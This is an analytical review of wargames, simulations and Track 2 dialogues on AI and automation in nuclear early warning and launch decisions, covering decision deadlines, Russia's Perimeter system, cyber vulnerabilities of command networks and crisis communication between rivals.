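The president would have 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes to decide if the missile were land-based, but no time if it came from a submarine and arrived in 15 minutes. If officers could reach him in six minutes instead of ten, he would have four minutes in the submarine case. But American silos are far inland. A submarine missile would reach Washington sooner, so it might threaten the president before it threatened the missiles he was trying to save.

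### What AI could speed up

AI might save time mainly between the first detection and the president's briefing. Software could match signals from different satellites, calculate where the missiles will land and prepare a summary while officers are still joining the call. It could also prepare the strike options. It can't make the president understand the options any faster, and the rule requiring two people to act independently before a launch is deliberately slow.

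AI also cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Suppose the radars first pick up the missiles at minute 12, and the president must give any order by minute 25. If AI brings him into the call at minute 6 instead of minute 10, he has 19 minutes instead of 15, but still only 13 after the radar data arrives. During the extra four minutes, he has a warning from only one kind of sensor, which in the earlier example meant a 9 per cent chance of attack.

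The president could still use those four minutes to reach more advisers or move to a safer place. But an early call also involves him in alarms that officers would otherwise have rejected. In 1979, officers dismissed NORAD's false attack warning in under six minutes without involving President Carter. If software had called Carter within three minutes, he might have been asking for his options while officers were still comparing the display with the sensors.

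### Would leaders keep the time saved?

Supporters of AI in warning, like participants in the BOUNDAR(ies) project, hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time for judgment.

The opposing argument is that other changes would use up the time. A rival might deploy missiles that arrive sooner, or commanders who can present the options earlier might expect an earlier answer. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a theoretical paper that has not been peer reviewed, asserts that modern military systems already shorten the time for decisions.

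Suppose AI extends the president's decision time from 15 to 19 minutes, and a rival then deploys missiles that arrive six minutes sooner. The president now has 13 minutes, two fewer than before, but would have had only nine without AI. AI caused the loss only if it led the rival to deploy the faster missiles. That might happen if the rival thought AI had made American launch under attack more reliable, but a state that wants to destroy missiles in their silos already has good reason to want fast weapons.

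Faster analysis could also make people expect a faster decision, and that worry is harder to answer. If the options are ready at minute 6, a general may press for a decision at minute 15 even though the order could wait until minute 25. A government could guard against this by barring anyone from asking the president for a launch decision before the radars have had time to report. No published exercise seems to have given players faster analysis and recorded what they did with the extra minutes.

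A president could gain much more time without AI. The deadline exists because silo-based missiles are vulnerable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, writes that fear of a surprise attack leads the United States and Russia to keep many nuclear weapons on high alert. But American submarines at sea could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed. A president willing to lose the silo-based missiles could therefore wait until the first explosions or later, provided that someone with authority survived to give the order.

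### Fifteen minutes in the bunker

Weiner and Kütt named their simulation The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Borger (2021) gives a first-hand account of it in the Guardian article *15 minutes to save the world*.

The player, as president, sits in the Oval Office until a siren sounds and a military officer leads them to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and officials report with high confidence that they are heading for the United States. The likely targets are missile silos, and the attack would kill an estimated two million Americans. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A Secret Service officer talks about evacuation while someone else explains the attack. When Borger played, he took several minutes to realise that he could have the siren turned off.

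With 12 minutes and 44 seconds left, a general tells the player that the whole land-based missile force will be lost if the clock reaches zero without a decision. The military aide then sets out three options:

| Option | Main targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike on nuclear forces | Missile silos, major submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full strike on nuclear forces | Nuclear forces more broadly | 10–25 million |
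| Wider strike | Also leaders and industries that sustain the war | 30–45 million |

Borger chose none of the options. He asked whether a cyberattack might have caused the warning, and his aides said they couldn't be sure. He ordered retaliation only after the first missiles had landed and the attack was confirmed. His advisers suggested delegating launch authority to the vice president in case he died first.

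Kütt told Borger that the great majority of players had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds of players launched. The two accounts may cover different groups of players, or may differ in how they count people who delayed. Riles also says the president has seven minutes to decide, perhaps because the journey to the bunker and the briefing take up much of the 15 minutes.

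Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, says the researchers collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, but its description doesn't give the number of participants. A summary of a seminar by Weiner and Kütt mentions one experiment and two controlled observations, without explaining what the experiment varied. Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), a deposit in a research archive, includes transcripts of the play and of interviews held afterwards, so other researchers should be able to count the choices themselves.

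Weiner's account of the players' reasons suggests that those who launched didn't always believe the warning. She told Borger that some people probably picked an option just to get the experience over with. According to Riles, she also found that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and put protecting weapons ahead of human survival. The general's warning encourages that priority because it is about losing missiles. For a player who cares mainly about saving lives, losing the silo-based force is a reason to launch only if the loss would lead to more deaths later.

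No AI advised the president in the scenario Borger played. The simulation is therefore evidence about a short deadline combined with an official warning and a list of strikes, but it can't show whether players would have trusted an AI more or less than the general.

Weiner, one of the designers, hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy as well as to study behaviour, according to *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, a press release from Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons and funded the project. An absent adviser and a blaring siren are plausible, but they also make the system look bad. An aide asked Borger how he could face the country if he failed to respond. A calmer script, or an aide who asked how he would face the country after a mistaken launch, might have produced fewer strikes.

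With more time, the briefing could also be fuller. *A Sobering Duty* (2025), a CSIS paper by Elizabeth Kos and Rebecca Davis Gibbons (reprinted in The Republic of Agora, 2025), says a president considering nuclear use would hear about the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications, and would probably take advice from the defense secretary and other senior advisers. The passage describes any decision to use nuclear weapons. This much briefing and advice seems hard to fit into a missile's flight time.

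### The option nobody mentions

Weiner later tested whether people launch partly because nobody offers them the choice not to. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which some people saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people held back when they saw that option. The additional people who held back would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths.

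Weiner concludes that these people had wanted to refuse all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask for a fourth choice. They may instead have taken the list as instructions or assumed that the survey required a strike. The experiment varied the list but not the deadline, so it doesn't show that haste made people forget they could refuse.

Adding options can also make a nuclear strike more likely. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon against Iran to save US troops. Some chose between no strike and a single strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version of the question and two million in another. When people could choose either strike or no strike, more of them chose the one that would kill 100,000. Psychologists call this the decoy effect, because the worse option makes the other look acceptable.

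A president with ten minutes to decide has little chance to ask what an AI left out when it drafted or ranked strike options. If the AI presents a devastating plan next to a smaller one, the smaller plan may look moderate even if it would kill millions. Weiner proposes giving the choice not to launch the same visual and spoken emphasis as the strikes. Designers could easily build that into an AI's display, though it would need testing with people who face a missile warning and a deadline.

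### Do better sensors speed up a crisis?

CSIS ran slower exercises in 2019 for On the Radar, its project on new surveillance technology. The Project on Nuclear Issues' *Under the Nuclear Shadow* describes eight sessions with nearly 150 people in all, including senior officials, young researchers and military operators. Five sessions used the "Blind Spot" scenario, in which China puts pressure on Taiwan and American satellites stop sending images. In the other three, North Korean troops have taken hostages and crossed into South Korea.

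A technology team proposed ways to collect more information, and a policy team acting as senior officials voted on each one. The published table counts the following approvals:

| Technology | China scenario | North Korea scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Underwater drones | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
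| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Cyber espionage through unknown software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| AI analysis software | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small sensors placed on the ground | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

AI analysis accounted for nine of the 124 proposals, or about 7 per cent, although some of the drones and underwater vehicles were also autonomous. The policy teams approved eight of those nine, compared with about 61 per cent of the other proposals. Nine votes are very few, but the preference fits the teams' main concern, which was to avoid provoking the enemy by crossing its borders, since the software analyses data the United States already has.

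Some policy teams approved the AI only if operators already had high confidence in it and had tested it before a crisis, unlike the BOUNDAR(ies) players who were willing to test it during one. These teams also wanted to share the AI's results with allies but not its methods, which would leave allies unable to judge how reliable the results were.

The exercises can't show whether better information slowed or hastened military decisions, because players voted on whether to collect it, not on how to act on it. Obtaining the information was slow, though, because policy teams kept asking what each sensor would reveal that a safer one could not, and demanded more "homework" from the technology teams. Drone proposals led to especially long debates, even when the policy team eventually approved them. In the North Korea scenario, where fighting had already begun, the teams often discussed when, rather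 than whether, to use a capability.

This kind of debate could prevent a government from making a rash deployment, but there is no time for it during a 30-minute missile flight. Any sensor meant to help assess a missile warning has to be working before the warning arrives, and officers need to have agreed beforehand on what it would mean if the sensor detects nothing.

The Project on Nuclear Issues says it designed the exercises to inform discussion, not to produce replicable numbers. The published figures also conflict in places. The table lists one approval of crewed aircraft in the North Korea scenario, but according to the text there were none.

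### What time pressure does to trust

No study comparing deadlines has shown whether people trust a nuclear warning more when they have less time. Tao gave every participant 105 seconds per crisis, about four seconds for each indicator. Kahn and colleagues used limits of ten and seven seconds in the aircraft task, but their main comparisons did not concern the time limit.

The case that deadlines affect trust therefore rests on evidence from other fields. The best-supported finding, from psychology, is the trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which people who have to answer faster make more mistakes. Laboratory studies of choice also find that people under severe time pressure look at less of the information and concentrate on what seems most important. In a report for the European Leadership Network think tank, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*,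 Paul (2026) writes that mental shortcuts become particularly problematic in crises because information is incomplete and the consequences are so serious.

*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* turns this idea into a mathematical model. In the model, stress, bias and sensitivity to loss increase errors in perception and reasoning, while more time reduces them. The model helps state the argument precisely, but it assumes the effect of time rather than measuring it.

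These findings don't show which information a hurried leader would ignore. A single AI estimate is quicker to read than several sensor reports, so a president might follow it without noticing that the radars had detected nothing. But he might also ignore the AI and act on what he already expected. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in the seven minutes or so between its take-off and the decision to fire. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code, which the crew misread or misreported. Time pressure could plausibly increase automation bias in one crisis and algorithm aversion in another.

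A short deadline can also change a player's decision without changing their trust in the warning. A player who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of attack might hold back with 15 minutes left but launch with one minute left, because there is no time to wait for another report. Someone who saw only the launch might conclude that the player had come to believe the warning.

Researchers could separate these effects by randomly giving players five or 15 minutes to respond to the same AI warning and asking them to estimate the chance of attack before they decide. Some warnings would need to be true and others false. Suppose 30 per cent of players with the longer deadline launched on a false warning and 50 per cent of those with the shorter one did. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group. Both groups would also need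 to receive the same evidence at the start. If the radar report arrived at minute 8, only the players with 15 minutes would see it, and researchers couldn't tell whether the extra time or the extra information had changed their decisions.

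## Do players automate alert or launch when their command system is threatened?

Some teams in the International Crisis War Game, a large wargame on cyberattacks and nuclear command run by Schneider and colleagues, planned to let junior commanders launch or to adopt "dead hand" orders for retaliation. They made these plans after learning that a rival could cut off their nuclear forces. Both options make part of the decision in advance, in case the government doesn't have time to order retaliation. The published results don't include the number of teams that made such plans, and the threat they faced was hacking, not AI.

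### Protecting the ability to retaliate

An enemy who kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications might prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. Dispersing forces, for example by sending submarines to sea and mobile missiles out of their bases, makes the weapons harder to destroy but doesn't help if no order reaches them. A higher alert level speeds up the response to any order that arrives, while pre-delegation removes the need for one. With automated retaliation, a computer gives the order once its sensors detect certain conditions.

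These measures can make a crisis safer in one respect, because leaders who are sure they can retaliate have less reason to strike first. But dispersal and alerts can alarm a rival, and pre-delegation and automation make a launch that no leader wanted more likely.

### How automatic is Perimeter?

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the best-known system for retaliating after a country's leaders have died. RBC's *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, a Russian explainer, says that work on it began in 1974 and it entered service in January 1985. Its central component is a missile that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. In a 1984 test, one of these missiles took off near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus, and sent a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then hit a test range in Kamchatka.

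Perimeter was only one part of a longer procedure. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs it mainly from memoirs, interviews and a few Soviet documents:

1. In peacetime, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the warning system reports an attack, the leaders can send a "preliminary command". This opens the channels for a launch order and authorises a reserve command post to give one under certain conditions.
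3. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
4. If the leaders are still alive, they decide whether to retaliate. They might decide not to after a single explosion that could be an accident.
5. If there have been explosions and the reserve post establishes that the leadership and the General Staff's central post are lost, it can order the launch. Perimeter's missiles can carry that order directly to the silos.

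People often use "Dead Hand" to mean a version in which a computer takes the last step alone. Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on during high tension and told the adversary. The idea didn't win enough support among the leadership, and according to the documents the system never operated that way. It is unknown how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. In Wired magazine's popular account, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the decision falls to whoever is on duty, possibly a 25-year-old junior officer.

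There is little official information about Perimeter. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missiles, said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin (2019), in *RUSSIA’S NC3 AND EARLY WARNING SYSTEMS*, treats most other claims about the system as rumour, including the claim that it runs on AI. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* has a longer version of Karakaev's statement, in which he said that if an order couldn't reach some of the launchers, Perimeter's missiles could deliver it. The statement doesn't make clear whether a person or a machine would give the order.

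The question came up again in September 2026, when journalists reported that Russia had greatly expanded an underground command centre in the Urals. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises their investigation. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, highlights a claim by one of the developers of Perimeter, as Dead Hand is also known, that the modernised system can skip the final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. But Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, argues that Russia never deactivated the system and that the building work does not suggest a change in the principles of command.

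Both claims may be true, because the developer described what the system can do and Podvig described how Russia appears to run it. Documents from the 1980s can't rule out an automatic mode that engineers added later, but one developer's statement doesn't show that Russia has adopted it.

### Hacking as the threat

Schneider and colleagues ran their game with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power. In the first crisis, Other State, an equally strong neighbour, stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, Other State invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

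The researchers randomly assigned teams to one of four conditions. Some teams had only an exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command network and stop it from launching. Some had only a vulnerability, meaning Other State could do the same to them. The rest had both or neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were almost identical. Each attack had a high chance of success, but nobody knew how long it would work.

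| Team's condition | Raised nuclear alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 81 per cent of all teams raised their nuclear alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons. Almost 90 per cent of teams with an exploit went on alert, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

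Fear of losing control didn't push teams towards alert or a first strike. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. Having an exploit seems to have emboldened the teams that had one. Many of these teams planned to disable Other State's nuclear forces, and at least some raised their alert in case Other State hit back.

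The nuclear-use result is fairly strong despite the small numbers. If the four conditions had about 28 teams each, the percentages correspond to roughly six teams and three teams. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine of these teams had an exploit would be only about 1 in 500. The alert result in the first crisis is much weaker. Teams with and without an exploit differed by about 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly −6 to 29).

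### What teams wrote about delegating and automating

Schneider and colleagues expected teams with vulnerable command systems to choose pre-delegation and automation more often, but the article gives no count and no comparison between conditions. It reports that "many teams" turned to them and quotes passages from the teams' written plans.

Four of the quoted plans bear directly on the question, and all came from teams with a vulnerability:

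- One team would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its strategic nuclear forces.
- Another would protect its command system by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level".
- A third would announce that every nuclear site and submarine had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.
- A fourth would let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and would tell Other State so.

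Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to take people out of the launch decision. The quotations support this less clearly than they support pre-delegation. The last plan explicitly gives authority to human commanders, and the third probably does too. "Dead hand orders" could mean sealed instructions for officers, and an "autonomous level" could mean units that act without orders from the capital. One player's survey answer is also weak evidence of support for automation, because it said the vulnerability encouraged "devolution and autonomy" but also a move back to analogue equipment.

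The fourth plan is dangerous even with people in charge, because a commander who loses contact with the capital has to decide whether the cause is a cyberattack, a broken cable or a software fault. Other State's attack was designed to be hard to trace. Such an attack was also likely, since in the second crisis 82 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it against the rival's command system, as did 92 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. If two such teams had played each other, one side's cyberattack, meant to prevent a nuclear war, could have set off the other's retaliation. The warning might have deterred the attack, but the game couldn't test this because no team had a live opponent.

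The treatment also presented a worst case. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a single cyberattack is unlikely to disable a country's nuclear forces unless its command system is highly centralised with very few backups. With a less severe vulnerability, fewer teams might have seen a need to delegate.

### Whether a rival believes the threat

Several teams wanted their rival to know about these arrangements. An automated threat deters only if the other side believes that the machine is on and will do what its owner says it will. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested part of this with about 1,860 members of the British public in two surveys and 117 British MPs in a third.

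In a scenario set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version President Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI launches automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack.

When the threat was automated, people in the first public survey thought a nuclear strike was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed the line. They also put the chance of an accidental strike about 13 points higher and were less willing to support British military action. The second survey used milder wording and found similar effects, except that the drop in support for military action was not statistically significant.

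The members of parliament put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, but they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from an automated threat.

All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this to a rival. Even with that confirmation, about 42 per cent of the first public sample supported military action. If leaders had also chosen military action, the system would either have launched or turned out to be a bluff.

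### Reassurance or a faster accident?

Supporters of automated retaliation argue that new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave leaders too little time to respond, so a rival might hope to win by striking first. If automation makes retaliation certain, they say, the rival has nothing to gain and the threatened leaders don't have to rush.

The Soviet procedure supports part of this argument. After a warning, leaders could send the preliminary command and wait for explosions, confident that someone could retaliate if they died. But backup posts and communication channels gave them that confidence, and, as far as Podvig can establish, it didn't require removing the last human decision.

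Suppose a country already has an officer in a protected bunker who can order retaliation. Replacing that officer with a computer reduces the risk of nuclear war only if

extra attacks deterred > false triggers × share the officer would have stopped

where each term covers the same period and a mistaken launch is as harmful as an enemy attack. With invented numbers, suppose the launch conditions appear to be met by mistake in 0.5 per cent of crises, and the officer would stop nine in ten of the resulting launches. Removing the officer adds 0.45 percentage points to the risk of a mistaken launch. If the chance of an enemy attack was 1 per cent, automation would have to cut it to below 0.55 per cent. If it was only 0.3 per cent, even perfect deterrence wouldn't make up for the extra mistakes.

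Automation would also probably not deter many more attacks than the officer does, because an enemy who expects the officer to retaliate nine times out of ten already has little reason to attack.

The risk of a mistake depends heavily on what triggers the launch. The 1983 satellite alarm could not have met Perimeter's conditions by itself, because there were no nuclear explosions and the leaders were still in contact. The machine in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario launches on a warning alone, so a similar false alarm could start a nuclear war before anyone checked it.

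Requiring several conditions helps less if one event can satisfy them all. If leaders had already sent the preliminary command, an accidental nuclear explosion in the capital could both register on the sensors and cut off the leadership. Leaders might recognise a lone explosion as an accident, but a computer would do so only if its programmers had planned for that case. RAND, an American research institute, lists the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to inadvertent nuclear conflict.

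Automation can also remove human checks long before the launch decision. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Soviet satellite warning system removed a visual channel that let operators assess the situation themselves. They argued that experts had written and tested the software, while operators had less training and emotion could sway their judgment. In 1983, Petrov had looked for visual confirmation before he judged the alarm false. An operator can still use a separate channel to argue that a warning is wrong, but the system raises the threat level automatically.

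Schneider and colleagues instead recommend a command network with fewer central hubs and more routes between its parts. An attacker would then be less confident of disabling it, and leaders would have less reason to delegate or automate. But Schneider (2026) later argued that complex networks raise the risk of accidents, while centralised ones can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation.

### Living with an automated alert

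The published accounts of BOUNDAR(ies), the CSIS games, The Nuclear Biscuit and the International Crisis War Game do not describe players setting an automated alert posture and then dealing with its errors. In the International Crisis War Game, teams wrote one plan for each crisis, and nothing they did in the first affected the second. A team could give its commanders launch authority without learning that one of them had misread a communications failure. Schneider and colleagues left out consequences so that they could compare teams fairly, but this also meant that teams faced no penalty for choosing risky arrangements.

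An exercise could test this by letting players choose how strong a warning must be before software raises the alert level. Suppose they choose a setting that produces a false alarm in 1 per cent of hours. Over a three-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alert would be

1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52 per cent

if each hour were independent. With a second team using the same setting, the chance that at least one side would go on alert by mistake would rise to about 76 per cent. The other side's software might then detect real bombers being armed and raise its own alert, which would look to the first side like confirmation of the original alarm. Players would have to decide whether to switch the software off just when it seemed to be right.

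## What do exercises with participants from rival states show?

No published account seems to describe an exercise in which players from rival nuclear states responded to an AI's warning of attack. The nearest cases match this only in part. In February 2026, Indians and Pakistanis played through two nuclear crises, but without AI warnings. Americans and Chinese have role-played a fatal accident caused by a military algorithm, but nuclear weapons weren't involved. American and Russian experts discussed faked early-warning data, but apparently didn't play out a scenario involving it.

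All three cases come from Track 2 or Track 1.5 dialogues. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different states, and Track 1.5 dialogues also include officials in a private capacity.

### What a scripted rival can't show

BOUNDAR(ies) drew its officials from the American government, and the CSIS games scripted the rival's moves. Neither could show how Chinese or Russian officials would have interpreted the players' actions.

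When participants come from rival states, organisers can compare what one team meant by an action with how the other team interpreted it. Suppose American software puts bombers on alert by mistake. An exercise with only American players can show how quickly Americans discover the error, but only players from the rival state can show whether they would take the alert for an attack, whether they would believe the explanation, and what would reassure them.

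Organisers could measure what reassures the rival team by asking it to estimate the chance of attack after each message or action. If the estimate stays at 40 per cent after an apology and drops to 10 per cent once the crews visibly unload the bombers, the unloading reassured the team.

### Two crises in Bahrain

The India–Pakistan simulations are the best-documented case. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank, ran them in Bahrain with British government funding. Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote the BOUNDAR(ies) study, helped design them.

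Yellow stood for India and Purple for Pakistan. Each team had eight roles: a leader, a defence minister, a foreign minister, two diplomats, two ministers for intelligence and broadcasting, and a military operations chief with a hotline to the other side. The crisis began with an explosion in Yellow's capital, followed by a Yellow airstrike on a suspected terrorist camp in Purple. The teams then played four rounds, without knowing which would be the last. Each team could take up to six actions per round, and BASIC staff decided the outcomes. BASIC kept outside powers from intervening to see what the two sides would do without American mediation.

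In the first simulation, Indians played Yellow and Pakistanis played Purple. Yellow phoned Purple to explain that its airstrike wasn't meant to harm the Purple state. Purple's operations chief replied that Purple would restore its sovereignty "come what may". Yellow then asked Blue, which stood for the United States, to tell Purple that it wanted to calm the crisis, but Purple refused Blue's call and attacked. Purple considered its strike measured, but Yellow's leader concluded, "we want to de-escalate, but they want to escalate". When Yellow tried the hotline again in the last round, nobody answered, and the simulation ended without a ceasefire.

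Each team was most willing to talk just after it had retaliated. Its offer to talk therefore reached the other side just after an attack, when accepting would look weak.

The participants swapped countries for the second simulation. Yellow, now a Pakistani team, struck an air base in Purple that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. The team had picked the target in a hurry at the end of a round and hadn't consciously decided to cross a nuclear threshold, but Purple's defence minister called the strike an attempt "to degrade our nuclear capabilities". Neither team could see the misreading, but BASIC could because it had observers in both rooms.

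Purple later moved tactical nuclear weapons forward and planted a false news story that submarines from Red (which stood for China) able to fire nuclear missiles had arrived at a Purple port. Yellow's operations chief saw an "imminent risk" of nuclear attack. An AI that scans the news for signs of war could pick up the same story and seem to confirm it.

In the final round, the teams agreed a ceasefire and a joint investigation of terrorism in both countries. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this partly to the players' fear shifting from the enemy to a crisis that neither side controlled. The players' remarks support a less hopeful explanation at least as well. Both teams thought they had done enough damage to claim victory at home, and Purple's leader said so directly. Yellow's defence minister admitted afterwards, "We thought the ceasefire was a bluff", and Yellow kept its forces on high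 alert.

### More calls and more escalation

In the second simulation the operations chiefs spoke in every round, yet the crisis came closer to nuclear war than the first one did. This doesn't prove that the calls made things worse, since a more dangerous crisis gives people more reason to call, and BASIC ran each version only once. But the calls weren't enough to reassure anyone. Purple had just struck a Yellow army base when it told Yellow that it had no interest in escalating further.

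Wheeler and colleagues recommend a different kind of message, in which the sender explains why an action was defensive, acknowledges that it might not look that way, asks how the other side saw it, and offers reassurance. No team sent such a message in either simulation, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Participants also proposed a hotline between leaders and a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. BASIC wants to study whether such measures would have changed the course of the two crises.

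BASIC had hoped that swapping countries would help participants understand their rivals, but it seems to have hardened their views, because they played the other country as they already imagined it. One Pakistani playing Yellow argued for using the crisis to "establish dominance over Purple". The second simulation therefore shows more about how Pakistanis expect India to behave than about how it would behave.

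The same problem affects any exercise in which people play a foreign rival. *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes students in Washington who represented the five recognised nuclear powers and negotiated a fictional treaty on AI in nuclear command. The exercise may have taught them a good deal about negotiation, but it can't show which terms Russia or China would accept.

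BASIC deliberately left out accidents. Missiles could be intercepted but could never hit the wrong building, so no team had to convince its rival that something had gone wrong. This is a large omission for studying AI. Khan (2026) argues that AI speeds up war between India and Pakistan, whose conventional clashes quickly lead to nuclear signalling. In a later version, the organisers could secretly tell Yellow that its targeting software had chosen the air base by mistake, and leave Yellow to explain this on the hotline.

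### "It was the algorithm"

American and Chinese participants have role-played a simpler version of that problem. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a tabletop scenario with two invented countries, in which one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The country responsible says it didn't intend the attack and its algorithm failed. A former senior American official who took part in the dialogue said the participants very quickly recognised that neither side would believe such a claim.

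This is one anonymous American's account, and DefenseScoop doesn't name the organisers or say how many people played. The Americans also wanted to convince the Chinese participants that broad principles for military AI weren't enough without technical detail.

The participants' conclusion is easy to defend, however, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also have good reason to blame its software. Suppose, using invented figures, that the victim's leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance the attack was an accident. They expect the other government to claim an error after 95 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so the claim raises their estimate of the chance of an accident only to about 23 per cent.

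Evidence that is hard to fake would change the estimate much more. If the attacker could produce convincing technical records after 60 per cent of real accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, such records would be 12 times as likely after an accident as after an attack, and the chance of an accident would rise to 75 per cent.

The participants then discussed how to provide such evidence. The official doubted that either country would let the other lead an investigation into its military, so the group worked on standards for finding the cause of an accident and for keeping a weapon out of service until it was fixed. These standards could help after a plane crash, but a false nuclear alert might leave only minutes to respond. A government could probably do little more than cancel the alert where its rival could see it, unless the two had agreed beforehand what records they would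 exchange.

The two sides would also need to agree on what makes a system reliable. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official startled the Americans by proposing a "75% safety level", although he may have been joking. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who took part from about 2020, said the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions.

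### Faked warnings, discussed with Russians

NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) deals more directly with early warning. It reports on a Track 2 dialogue between American and Russian experts, which grew out of talks in Moscow in 2019 and continued online until the end of 2021. The experts considered scenarios in which hackers fake the signals from radars or satellites, or tamper with machine-learning tools that advise decision-makers. In another scenario, one country hacks a system to collect data, and the other mistakes the intrusion for preparation for an attack. NTI presents these as illustrative scenarios for discussion, so they show what the experts feared but not how Russian or American players would have responded.

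The resulting report proposes that both countries stay out of each other's nuclear command and warning systems. It also proposes that any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent require approval from whoever can authorise nuclear use.

The second proposal may restrain a reckless agency, but it offers less protection against reckless leaders. In the International Crisis War Game, most of the cabinets that could attack their rival's nuclear command network did so in the second crisis. Under the first proposal, neither country could easily verify that the other was complying. NTI acknowledges that verification might be impossible and suggests relying on shared guidelines and exchanges of information.

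### A workshop that others could adapt

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has published a format that could bring rivals together without asking them to simulate a war. IST used it at a one-day workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025 with more than 60 participants. Small groups explored four imagined worlds that differed in how far countries had put AI into nuclear command and whether international norms restrained its use.

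| World | AI in nuclear command | International norms | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread | Strong | Human control may fail under the pressure of a crisis |
| AI Arms Race | Rapid, including automatic updates to target lists | None | Errors and deception could escalate before people step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support such as logistics and maintenance | Strong | Countries may drift into dependence on AI, or fall behind less cautious rivals |
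| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the US and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Weak and unenforceable | False alarms in the less cautious countries |

The groups worked through 18 set questions. Nine were about the world itself, including which eight to ten decisions or events would have to happen by 2030 to bring it about. Six covered decision support, targeting and warning, with two questions on each. On warning, groups discussed how AI affects detection and response times, and the risks of false alarms and of relying too much on AI-generated intelligence. The last three were about what worried participants most, what excited them most, and what researchers should study next.

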